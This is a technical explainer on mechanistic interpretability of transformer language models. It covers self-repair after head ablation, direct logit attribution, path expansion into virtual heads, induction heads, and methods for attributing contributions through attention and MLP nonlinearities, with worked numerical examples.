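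Copy suppression differs from erasure in how the earlier output reaches the later head. In GELU-4L, L0H2's output enters the erasing heads through their values, and they write its negative. In copy suppression, the earlier prediction enters through the query and determines where the head attends, while the suppressing vector comes from the position where the predicted word already appears in the context. Splitting L10H7's attribution by source position therefore assigns the negative contribution to the position of "love", but does not show that earlier heads triggered it by predicting "love".

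An ablation does show this connection. If we delete the heads that predict the repeated token, L10H7 has less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks, which offsets part of the loss. If we delete L10H7 instead, L11H10, a last-layer head that also performs copy suppression, has more to suppress.

### Measuring self-repair

All such changes count as self-repair. To measure it, we can compute direct logit attributions in both the normal run and the ablated run, with the normal run's scale as the divisor in both. If $\Delta$ stands for the value in the ablated run minus the value in the normal run, and component $c$ is the one we ablate, then

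$$\Delta z = \Delta D_c + \sum_{k \text{ after } c} \Delta D_k + \Delta_{\text{norm}},$$

where $z$ is the logit or logit difference, $D_k$ is the attribution of component $k$, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is the part due to the new scale of the final normalisation. Self-repair is everything except the first term, $\Delta z - \Delta D_c$. If a head's attribution drops from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The terms of the sum show which later components it comes from.

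*The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper, made this before-and-after comparison on a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the fact, as in a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". The researchers measured the logit of the model's most likely next token, then ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts in turn.

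For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's attribution, even though ablation can also lower the logit by disrupting later layers. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less after the ablation.

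At intermediate depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with an attribution of 1.0 would lower the logit by about 0.3. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the loss was restored. Earlier in the model, most of the repair came from attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than they had before the removal.

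Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes this backup behaviour in GPT-2. Dropout switches off random parts of a model during training, which might teach the remaining parts to compensate. Chinchilla also shows backup behaviour but was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still strengthen it in GPT-2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead of whole attention layers, and used text from The Pile instead of the narrower set of factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on up to a million tokens. Because each head has a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, they mostly analysed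 the 2% where its attribution was highest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's attribution, and the model did better without the head. For some Pythia-410M heads with large attributions, the attribution on a token had no clear relationship to the effect of the ablation. A rule such as "late heads lose 70% of their effect to repair" therefore doesn't hold for individual heads.

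Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, because an ablation usually reduces its divisor. Rushing and Nanda isolated this mechanism in Pythia models, where the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation can repair the ablation of a last-layer head. For one such head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the high-attribution tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's attribution was positive.

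Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation restores about 30% of a head's attribution. They calculated this percentage for each token and clipped it to between 0% and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement. Elsewhere they describe it as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if later changes restore 60% of a head's attribution and the normalisation alone restores 30%, the normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

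The last MLP layer contributes to the repair through a small number of neurons. In one experiment on Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most restored at least 10% of a head's attribution in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. These neurons often have negative attributions in the normal run, which become less negative when the head is missing. Which neurons respond depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some up and some down, so a few neurons do not account for the layer's whole contribution.

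On the name task, McDougall and colleagues divided the repair between two mechanisms. They ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name and measured the change in every later component's attribution. Weaker copy suppression in L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little in the normal run but copy the name when the main heads are missing.

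A further experiment showed that attribution would not reveal what triggers these backup heads. McDougall and colleagues fed the change that ablation makes to the main heads' output into the queries of later heads. They then removed the part of the change along the unembedding direction of the correct name, and most backup heads responded much as before. The signal must therefore lie largely in the rest of the vector, which contributes nothing to that name's logit when the scale is fixed.

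Researchers don't yet know why models compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may each improve the current prediction, so a later head can do a task that an earlier one has left undone. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution shrinks when they add its own output to its input, as if the task were already complete. As evidence against a general rule, they mention that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do not seem to undergo self-repair. Some of the repair may also be a side effect of ablation, which puts the model in a state that no real text produces.

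### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the before-and-after comparison to ask whether larger models repair more or less. They deleted heads that retrieve the correct name in the name task and divided the effect on the logit difference into five quantities:

- The deficit is the total attribution that the damaged heads lose.
- The harm is the amount by which the logit difference actually falls.
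- The release is the reduction in copy suppression.
- The backup response is the net change in the attributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- The normalisation term covers the new scale.

They are related by

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalisation}.$$

The equation is exact because the normalisation term is defined as whatever the attributions leave unexplained. A negative harm means the damaged model favours the correct name more strongly than the original did.

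In GPT-2 XL, deleting the ten retrieval heads with the highest attributions led to 0.97 logits of repair. The release accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation.

To compare model sizes, Gupta and colleagues used six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Deleting the ten strongest heads would do different amounts of damage in different models, because those heads contribute different amounts. They therefore adjusted the number of deleted heads in each model, and weakened one more if necessary, to reach a deficit of roughly 0.8 logits. They chose these settings on one set of prompts and took the measurements on 2,000 new ones. The table's last column gives the repair as a percentage of the deficit, and the backup response combines heads and MLP layers.

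| Model | Deficit | Release | Backup | Normalisation | Harm | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
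| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repair all of the damage, while the three larger ones repair less than half. Repair drops abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B rather than declining steadily with model size. Among the smaller models, most of the repair at 410M comes from weaker copy suppression, while almost all of it at 1B and 1.4B comes from the backup response.

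Part of the explanation for the largest models is that they have less suppression to release. In the normal run, copy suppression lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B. The peer-reviewed version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) also reports weaker copy suppression heads in larger models, including Llama-2 7B and 13B. However, Gupta and colleagues counted exactly two suppression heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, some of the release would be counted as part of the backup response instead.

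The net figures also hide much activity in the larger models. In another experiment, the researchers again deleted the retrieval heads, but held the main backup heads at their normal output so that they could not respond. At 12B, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88, although the net response of all the attention heads had been only 0.07. When the suppression heads could not respond either, the harm reached 1.02, more than the deficit of 0.85. The deletion must therefore also disrupt later computation, and the backup heads offset part of this disruption as well as the direct loss. At 2.8B, the harm without either response was 1.77, about twice the deficit.

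The paper's practical concern is compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing weights less precisely or deleting parts. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of selected retrieval heads to 4 bits, choosing a deficit of about 0.5 logits where possible. The harm was 55% of the deficit in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. A small model's tolerance of compression is therefore weak evidence that a larger model will tolerate it.

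All of these experiments use template sentences with two names. The reported uncertainty covers variation between prompts, but each family has only one trained model of each size, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from size and how much from chance differences in training.

### Overstated attribution or understated ablation

A head can have a large attribution even if deleting it barely changes the output. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but backed up by other components. The answer depends on what the later layers do when the head is left in place.

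A toy model from *The Hydra Effect* makes this clear. A component writes $x = u$, and a later one adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. Consider two versions of the later component:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

The first component has an attribution of $u$ in both versions, and setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both. With erasure, the output is always zero, so the component has no net influence on it and attribution overstates the component's importance. With self-repair, the output is $u$, and the component supplies all of it in the normal run, so ablation understates what the component does, although it correctly predicts what happens when the component is removed.

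Partial erasure belongs with the first case. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one adds $-0.7x$ in response. Deleting the early component lowers the logit by $0.3x$, which is its net contribution in the normal run. The formula counts the other $0.7x$ as self-repair, even though no component has taken over the deleted component's function. The release of copy suppression is similar, since it removes suppression that the deleted heads' output had triggered.

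A single number for self-repair therefore combines cases that require opposite conclusions about the head's attribution. The attributions of the responding components can separate them. If a component's contribution rises from −0.7 to 0 when the head is ablated, it was cancelling the head's output, and we should subtract that cancellation from the head's attribution. If it rises from 0 to 0.7, it is a backup, and the head's attribution fairly describes the normal run. The backup response in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* adds both kinds together, so it would have to be divided by component to show whether a particular head's attribution needs correcting.

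Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic that researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair. Researchers usually only need to decide whether a head belongs to a circuit, and a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, so these still stand out after substantial repair. Ablation is less reliable for heads near the threshold for inclusion. Suppose two heads contribute 1.0 and 0.5 to a logit difference, and backup heads restore 70% of the first contribution but 20% of the second. Deleting the first head lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.4, so ablation ranks the second head higher even though it contributes half as much in the normal run.

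## Expanding the logits into paths with fixed attention

Direct logit attribution doesn't show that the heads erasing L0H2's output in GELU-4L respond to that output. The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues splits the logits more finely, into terms that each give the tokens' contribution through a particular sequence of heads. The expansion is exact for attention-only transformers without normalisation, provided the attention patterns stay fixed at their recorded values.

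### One layer

Let $e_j$ be the vector that enters the residual stream at position $j$, and let $E$ stand for these vectors at all positions. Once its attention pattern is fixed, head $h$ is a linear operation $H^h$ on the stream. Its output at position $i$ is

$$(H^h X)_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h x_j, \qquad W^h = W_O^h W_V^h .$$

An attention layer keeps the stream and adds the output of its heads, so it acts as the identity $I$ plus a sum of heads. A one-layer model therefore computes

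$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(I + \sum_h H^h\Big)E = W_U E + \sum_h W_U H^h E .$$

The term $W_U E$ is the direct path, on which a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. It carries no information from other positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues find that it often captures token pairs that general grammar doesn't explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

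Each remaining term is a path through one head. These terms can be split by source position as before, but each source vector now holds only a token and its position. No information has moved between positions yet, so its origin is unambiguous.

The weights along such a path form a table, $W_U W^h W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The table shows how much each source token raises the logit of each output token when the head attends to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries. The query and key weights give a second table of the same size, which shows how strongly each current token attends to each source token. Together, the tables describe three-token patterns made up of an earlier source token, the current token and the next token.

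Splitting the pattern over two tables causes characteristic errors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table links all three tokens. The tables also don't determine the size of a contribution, because the softmax makes the attention to each source token depend on the scores of all the others.

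Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models without MLP layers or normalisation on a symbolic version of the name task with six names. A model with one layer and two heads solved the task perfectly, and its expansion has only three terms. One head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, so it raises the logits of both names. The other head's output lay closest to the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's, so it contributes most of the difference between the two logits.

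### Two layers

With heads $h$ in the first layer and $g$ in the second, the model is a product of two such sums:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(I + \sum_g H^g\Big)\Big(I + \sum_h H^h\Big)E .$$

Multiplying out gives

$$W_U E + \sum_h W_U H^h E + \sum_g W_U H^g E + \sum_{g,h} W_U H^g H^h E .$$

The direct path and the single-head paths are the same kinds of term as before. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the single-head paths full OV circuits. The new terms pass through one head in each layer. At position $i$, the two heads together write

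$$(H^g H^h E)_i = \sum_j (A^g A^h)_{ij}\; W^g W^h e_j .$$

This has the form of a single head with attention pattern $A^g A^h$ and output-value matrix $W^g W^h$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

Suppose both heads put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one. Their virtual head puts $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ on the token two places back, 0.18 on the previous token and 0.01 on the current one. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already provide any useful predictive information from the token two places back.

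*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares the expansion to perturbation theory, with the first layer's output as a perturbation of the embedding. Unlike a typical perturbation series, this one has finitely many terms and is exact however large the perturbation is.

### Counting paths and grouping them

At each layer, a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or skips the layer, which gives 13 choices. Two layers therefore have $13^2 = 169$ paths: one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads. Twelve layers have $13^{12}$ paths, about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

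Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived the same decomposition before Elhage and colleagues, and counted the paths by length. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of paths through exactly $l$ heads is

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l .$$

An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 paths through one head and 9,504 through two. About three quarters of all its paths go through 11 or 12 heads. GPT-2 small also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but the nonlinear functions in its MLP layers prevent us from expanding its logits into paths by simply multiplying out the layers.

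Nobody can inspect trillions of terms, and direct logit attribution avoids the problem by adding them up in groups. It collects every path by the last component it passes through. In the two-layer model, the output of a second-layer head is

$$H^g\Big(E + \sum_h H^h E\Big),$$

so its attribution combines its own single-head path with 12 virtual heads. A first-layer head's attribution contains one path, and the embedding's contains the direct path. The groups account for every path exactly once: $1 + 12 \times 1 + 12 \times 13 = 169$. In the twelve-layer model, the attribution of each last-layer head adds up $13^{11}$ paths, about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$.

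An invented example with one head in each layer shows what the grouping hides.

| Path | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Token → logits | 0.2 |
| Token → early head → logits | 0.3 |
| Token → late head → logits | 0.5 |
| Token → early head → late head → logits | 1.0 |
| Sum | 2.0 |

Direct logit attribution assigns 0.2 to the embedding, 0.3 to the early head and 1.5 to the late head. But the paths through the early head add up to 1.3, which is how much the logit difference would fall if we deleted that head and held the late head's attention pattern fixed.

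*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes direct logit attribution as missing influence that passes through later components. In the example, the 1.0 that the early head contributes through the late head is included in the total but credited to the late head. If we instead grouped paths by every component they touch, the direct path would get 0.2, the early head 1.3 and the late head 1.5. These add up to 3.0, which is more than the logit difference, because the 1.0 is counted for both heads.

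The expansion also shows when one head erases another's output. The virtual head formed by the two heads makes a negative contribution, which offsets the erased head's single-head path.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Elhage and colleagues explain the exactness condition with two runs of the model. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because every remaining step is a multiplication by fixed weights or an addition.

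In Dong and colleagues' theorem, each path has a product of weight matrices that is the same for every input and a product of attention patterns that depends on the input. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" in a prompt changes $E$ and can also change where every head attends. The expansion therefore accounts exactly for the recorded logits but does not predict the logits for the new prompt.

Biases cause little trouble, because Dong and colleagues can collect them all into a single term that does not depend on the input.

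Normalisation complicates the expansion. Each time a path enters a head, the divisor at that position rescales it, and the final normalisation rescales it again. Freezing all these divisors restores an exact sum over paths, but Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different layers are then hard to compare because different divisors have rescaled them.

Like the split by source position, the expansion does not explain why the heads attended where they did. For that, we can expand the attention scores, the numbers that enter the softmax. Leaving out a constant factor, the score that a second-layer head $g$ gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is

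$$S^g_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^g\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK}^g = (W_Q^g)^{\top} W_K^g .$$

$x_i$ and $x_j$ are each the sum of an embedding and 12 first-layer head outputs, so the score is a sum of $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms. One term involves only embeddings. Twelve involve a first-layer head on the query side alone, 12 on the key side alone, and 144 have a first-layer head on both sides.

An earlier head can thus affect a later one through any of three inputs:

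- In query composition, it changes what the later head looks for.
- In key composition, it changes which positions match.
- In value composition, it changes the information that the later head moves.

Only value composition creates virtual heads in the expansion of the logits. Query and key composition act through the attention pattern, which the expansion holds fixed. Each attention score is an exact sum of terms, but the softmax mixes these terms, so they do not translate directly into contributions to the logits.

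### Induction heads

The text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" contains the same surname three times, split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". After the third "Durs", a model can predict "ley" by finding an earlier "Durs" and copying the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues use the term "induction heads" for attention heads that do this. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses this text to identify heads 5 and 6 of a model's second layer as candidate induction heads, and reports that head 6 attends to the last occurrence of "ley".

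An induction head cannot do this alone. It has to attend to "ley" because of the token before it, but the embedding at "ley" contains no information about that neighbour. A previous-token head in the first layer supplies it:

1. At each earlier "ley", the previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Durs" into the stream.
2. The induction head's keys read this information, while its query at the current position represents "Durs". The match produces a high attention score at "ley".
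3. The induction head copies "ley" from there and raises its logit.

When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues also tested induction heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although the statistics of ordinary language could not have helped.

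The previous-token head matters here through key composition. Suppose the induction head chooses among ten positions, and attending fully to "ley" would add 4 to its logit, while the other nine positions add nothing. If the match raises the score at "ley" by 5 above the others, which are all equal, the attention weight there is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} \approx 0.94,$$

and the induction head adds about 3.8 to the logit. Without the previous-token head, all ten scores are equal, the weight drops to 0.1 and the contribution drops to 0.4.

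Direct logit attribution attributes the 3.8 to the induction head. The path expansion attributes it to the path from the token "ley" through the induction head. This path does not include the previous-token head. At the final position, the previous-token head only writes information about "Dudley", which need not favour "ley". The virtual head that combines the two heads carries "Durs" to the output, which doesn't help either. Deleting the previous-token head would barely change the logit of "ley" if we kept the induction head's pattern fixed, but would lower it by about 3.4 if the model recomputed the pattern.

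Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. An induction head's output-value weights should copy tokens, and the key-composition term in its attention scores should match identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens promotes itself, so a matrix that copies or matches tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues. For all the induction heads, the measures of how positive the eigenvalues were came out near the maximum for both copying and matching.

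The check provides evidence beyond the large key composition that first drew the researchers' attention to these heads, because a large composition term need not have positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying, since a matrix can have them and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

### Measuring composition

To find out which heads interact, Elhage and colleagues compared weight matrices directly. Their score for key composition between an early head $h$ and a later head $g$ is

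$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^g W^h \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^g \rVert_F\, \lVert W^h \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For query composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^g$ takes its place, and for value composition $W^g$ does. They then subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape. In the two-layer model they studied, only key composition appeared significant, and only between the induction heads and a single previous-token head.

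They later corrected this diagram. To save computation, their software had moved matrices from one end of a product to the other. This leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues of a product unchanged, but not its Frobenius norm. For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $AB$ is zero, while $BA = A$ has norm 1. The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to the link between induction heads and the previous-token head and filtered out other kinds of composition.

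In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model contains more composition than it first seemed to. The error affected only this diagram.

### How much longer paths matter

Small individual virtual heads could still matter together, because there are so many. Elhage and colleagues tested this without computing each path separately. Their algorithm runs the model repeatedly and allows paths through one more head each time:

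1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run.

In step 2, nothing is added to the residual stream after the embeddings, so the loss is that of the direct path alone. Every head reads only embeddings, so its saved output is its single-head path. Step 3 adds these outputs to the stream, which gives the loss with all paths through at most one head. In the same run, the second-layer heads read a stream that contains the first layer's single-head outputs, so their newly saved outputs include the virtual heads. For a two-layer model, the next run restores the original logits.

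If $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss when only paths through at most $n$ heads are kept, the marginal benefit of paths through exactly $n$ heads is $\mathcal{L}_{n-1} - \mathcal{L}_n$. In the two-layer model, the virtual heads had a small marginal benefit. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer mattered most. This analysis does not use the composition scores, so the error in the diagram does not affect it.

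The finding covers only value composition, because every run uses the original attention patterns. The important single-head paths through induction heads still depend on the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues also expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of head pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

Dong and colleagues also provide evidence in favour of short paths. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, attention without skip connections or MLP layers rapidly makes the vectors at all positions identical as depth increases. A path through many heads should therefore retain little information that distinguishes positions. To test this, they trained models to memorise label sequences, sort letters and identify the outer points of a set, then made predictions using randomly sampled paths of a single length. Paths through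 one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

This shows that short paths alone can account for much of the models' performance, but it doesn't rule out that long paths contribute jointly. The memorisation and sorting models had six layers of two heads, which gives 12 paths through one head and 240 through four. A sample of the same size therefore covers a much smaller share of the longer paths, and some of them may be useful only in combination.

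A path through two heads was essential in another of Adhikari's models, which had two layers with one head each and was trained on the symbolic name task. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query input, 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. Changing only the value input leaves the second head's attention pattern intact, so it removes only the virtual head. The query result is harder to interpret because an accuracy near zero is worse than guessing among six names. The altered query must have made the model favour wrong answers as well as removing information it needed.

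## Attributing through attention scores and MLP nonlinearities

The path expansion holds attention patterns fixed, so it gives the previous-token head in the induction example no credit for a match that contributes about 3.4 logits. Tracing influence through an attention score or an MLP layer requires dividing a nonlinear function's output among its inputs, which can be done in several defensible ways.

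### One neuron, several answers

Suppose an MLP neuron uses ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Component A contributes +3 to the neuron's input and component B contributes −2. The input is 1, so the output is also 1.

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Remove each input in turn | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 2 | −1 | 1 |

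Freezing the gate means treating ReLU as multiplication by 1, because the neuron is active in the recorded run. Removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing B raises it to 3. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the inputs one at a time. Adding A changes the output by 3 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second. Adding B changes it by 0 if it comes first and by −2 if it comes second.

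For any function with $f(0) = 0$, we can write

$$f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) + \underbrace{\big[f(a+b) - f(a) - f(b)\big]}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

Here $f(a)$ is 3, $f(b)$ is 0 and the interaction is −2. Freezing the gate assigns the whole interaction to B, Shapley values assign half to each input, and removal assigns all of it to each, so its shares don't add up to the total. The interaction is zero for every pair of inputs only if the function is linear. A nonzero interaction belongs to A and B jointly, and dividing it requires a convention that the weights and activations don't determine.

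Removal can also detect when a component is keeping a neuron off, which freezing the gate cannot do. If B contributed −4, the neuron would be off, and freezing the gate would give both components zero. Removal would give B a share of −3, because B alone keeps the neuron from firing.

Shapley values treat the inputs symmetrically and always add up to the total being attributed, but computing them exactly requires evaluating the function on every combination of inputs. The input to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small is a sum of 169 vectors, which have about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$ combinations. Researchers therefore either sample the orders in which inputs are added or use rules that need less computation.

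### Gradients and Taylor expansions

Gradient times input assigns each input $x_i$ the share $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. It holds the slope of the function fixed at its recorded value, and computing the shares of all inputs takes one forward and one backward pass. For the ReLU neuron, it gives the same result as freezing the gate.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so A and B get shares of 3.25 and −2.17. The shares are incomplete because they add up to 1.08 rather than 0.84, and where GELU is flat they are zero. Derivatives through the final normalisation, discussed earlier, are an extreme case of incompleteness because their shares always add up to zero.

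Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replace the slope at one point with its average along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{share}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\, dt .$$

The shares add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. With a baseline of zero, the average slope for the GELU neuron is 0.84, and the shares are 2.52 and −1.68. The method requires computing the gradient at many points along the line, and most of these points don't correspond to real text. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline for the ReLU neuron keeps B at −2 and sets only A to zero, A's share drops from 3 to 1.

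A Taylor expansion can keep the interaction as a separate term instead of dividing it. The polynomial that remains after cutting the expansion off at a chosen order is called a jet. To second order around zero, GELU is approximately $0.5z + 0.4z^2$. Substituting $z = a + b$ gives

$$\underbrace{0.5a + 0.4a^2}_{5.1} + \underbrace{0.5b + 0.4b^2}_{0.6} + \underbrace{0.8\,ab}_{-4.8} \approx 0.9 .$$

The expansion point and the order stay fixed. The terms add up to the output except for a remainder, here about 0.06. They can also be much larger than the output and cancel each other, and a different expansion point would change them all. The 169 vectors that enter the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small would produce 14,196 pairwise terms for each neuron.

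### Relevance propagation and the softmax

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and passes it back one layer at a time. It divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. For an activation function, this amounts to holding the ratio of output to input fixed, which again gives 2.52 and −1.68 for the GELU neuron. In a deep network, its results differ from those of integrated gradients because it uses only the recorded run.

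Attention multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the residual stream. Gradient times input credits the full product to each factor and so counts it twice. Relevance rules divide the product between the factors, for example equally. The same double counting arises in a gated MLP layer, which multiplies a gate by a content term.

The softmax is harder because two positions with scores of zero each receive an attention weight of 0.5, so the ratio of output to input has no finite value. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), a version of relevance propagation for transformers, uses a first-order Taylor expansion for the softmax. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) adopt the same rule in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* and acknowledge that it is not conservative. Part of the relevance goes to the expansion's constant term, which belongs to no input.

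In the induction head, this rule misses about two thirds of the score's effect. The score is 5 at "ley" and 0 elsewhere, so the softmax is nearly saturated, and raising the score slightly would add only about 0.22 logits per unit. The Taylor rule therefore attributes $5 \times 0.22 \approx 1.1$ logits to the score, while integrating the slope from a score of 0 to 5 gives the full 3.4. CP-LRP, a variant that treats the attention pattern as constant, attributes nothing to the score.

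### Tracing contributions back through the layers

Some methods avoid derivatives and estimate how much of each input token is present at each position. ALTI-Logit, introduced by Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, first splits each attention layer's logit contribution by source position. It then distributes each position's contribution among the input tokens that earlier layers mixed into it.

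The paper describes the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as a weighted average of the vectors before that layer, with coefficients $c^{\ell}_{ij}$ that sum to one. Multiplying the coefficient matrices of successive layers gives the proportion of each position's vector that comes from each input token. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ logits.

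The method needs only the recorded run, with its attention patterns and mixing coefficients held fixed. The token shares add up to what the attention layers write directly, excluding biases, while the MLP outputs at the final position remain separate terms. The method's weakness is that it assumes a token makes up the same proportion of a position's vector in every direction. If "upon" made up half of the vector but all 10 logits came from the other half, the method would still attribute 5 logits to "upon".

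Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked tokens were the ones that a grammatical rule depends on, such as the singular noun "report" when the model chooses "has" over "have". ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without mixing both matched these tokens better than gradient methods or methods that delete input tokens. ALTI-Logit did better than the simpler version when the relevant word was far from the prediction. The test assumes that the model relies on the same words as the rule. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two test sets because a quantifier such as "many" could also have indicated the correct answer.

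Information Flow Routes, which Ferrando and Voita published in 2024, also trace contributions backwards but ignore the target token. If a component writes $c$ and the sum is $x$, its weight is

$$\max\big(\lVert x \rVert_1 - \lVert x - c \rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the four-component example, the embedding, head A, head B and the MLP layer get 2, 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by the total gives 25%, 50%, 0% and 25%, whereas direct logit attribution gave 25%, 100%, −50% and 25%. The percentages are complete by construction, and the method is cheap because it needs no gradients. But it cannot show that head B works against the prediction, and it would give the same answer for any other predicted token.

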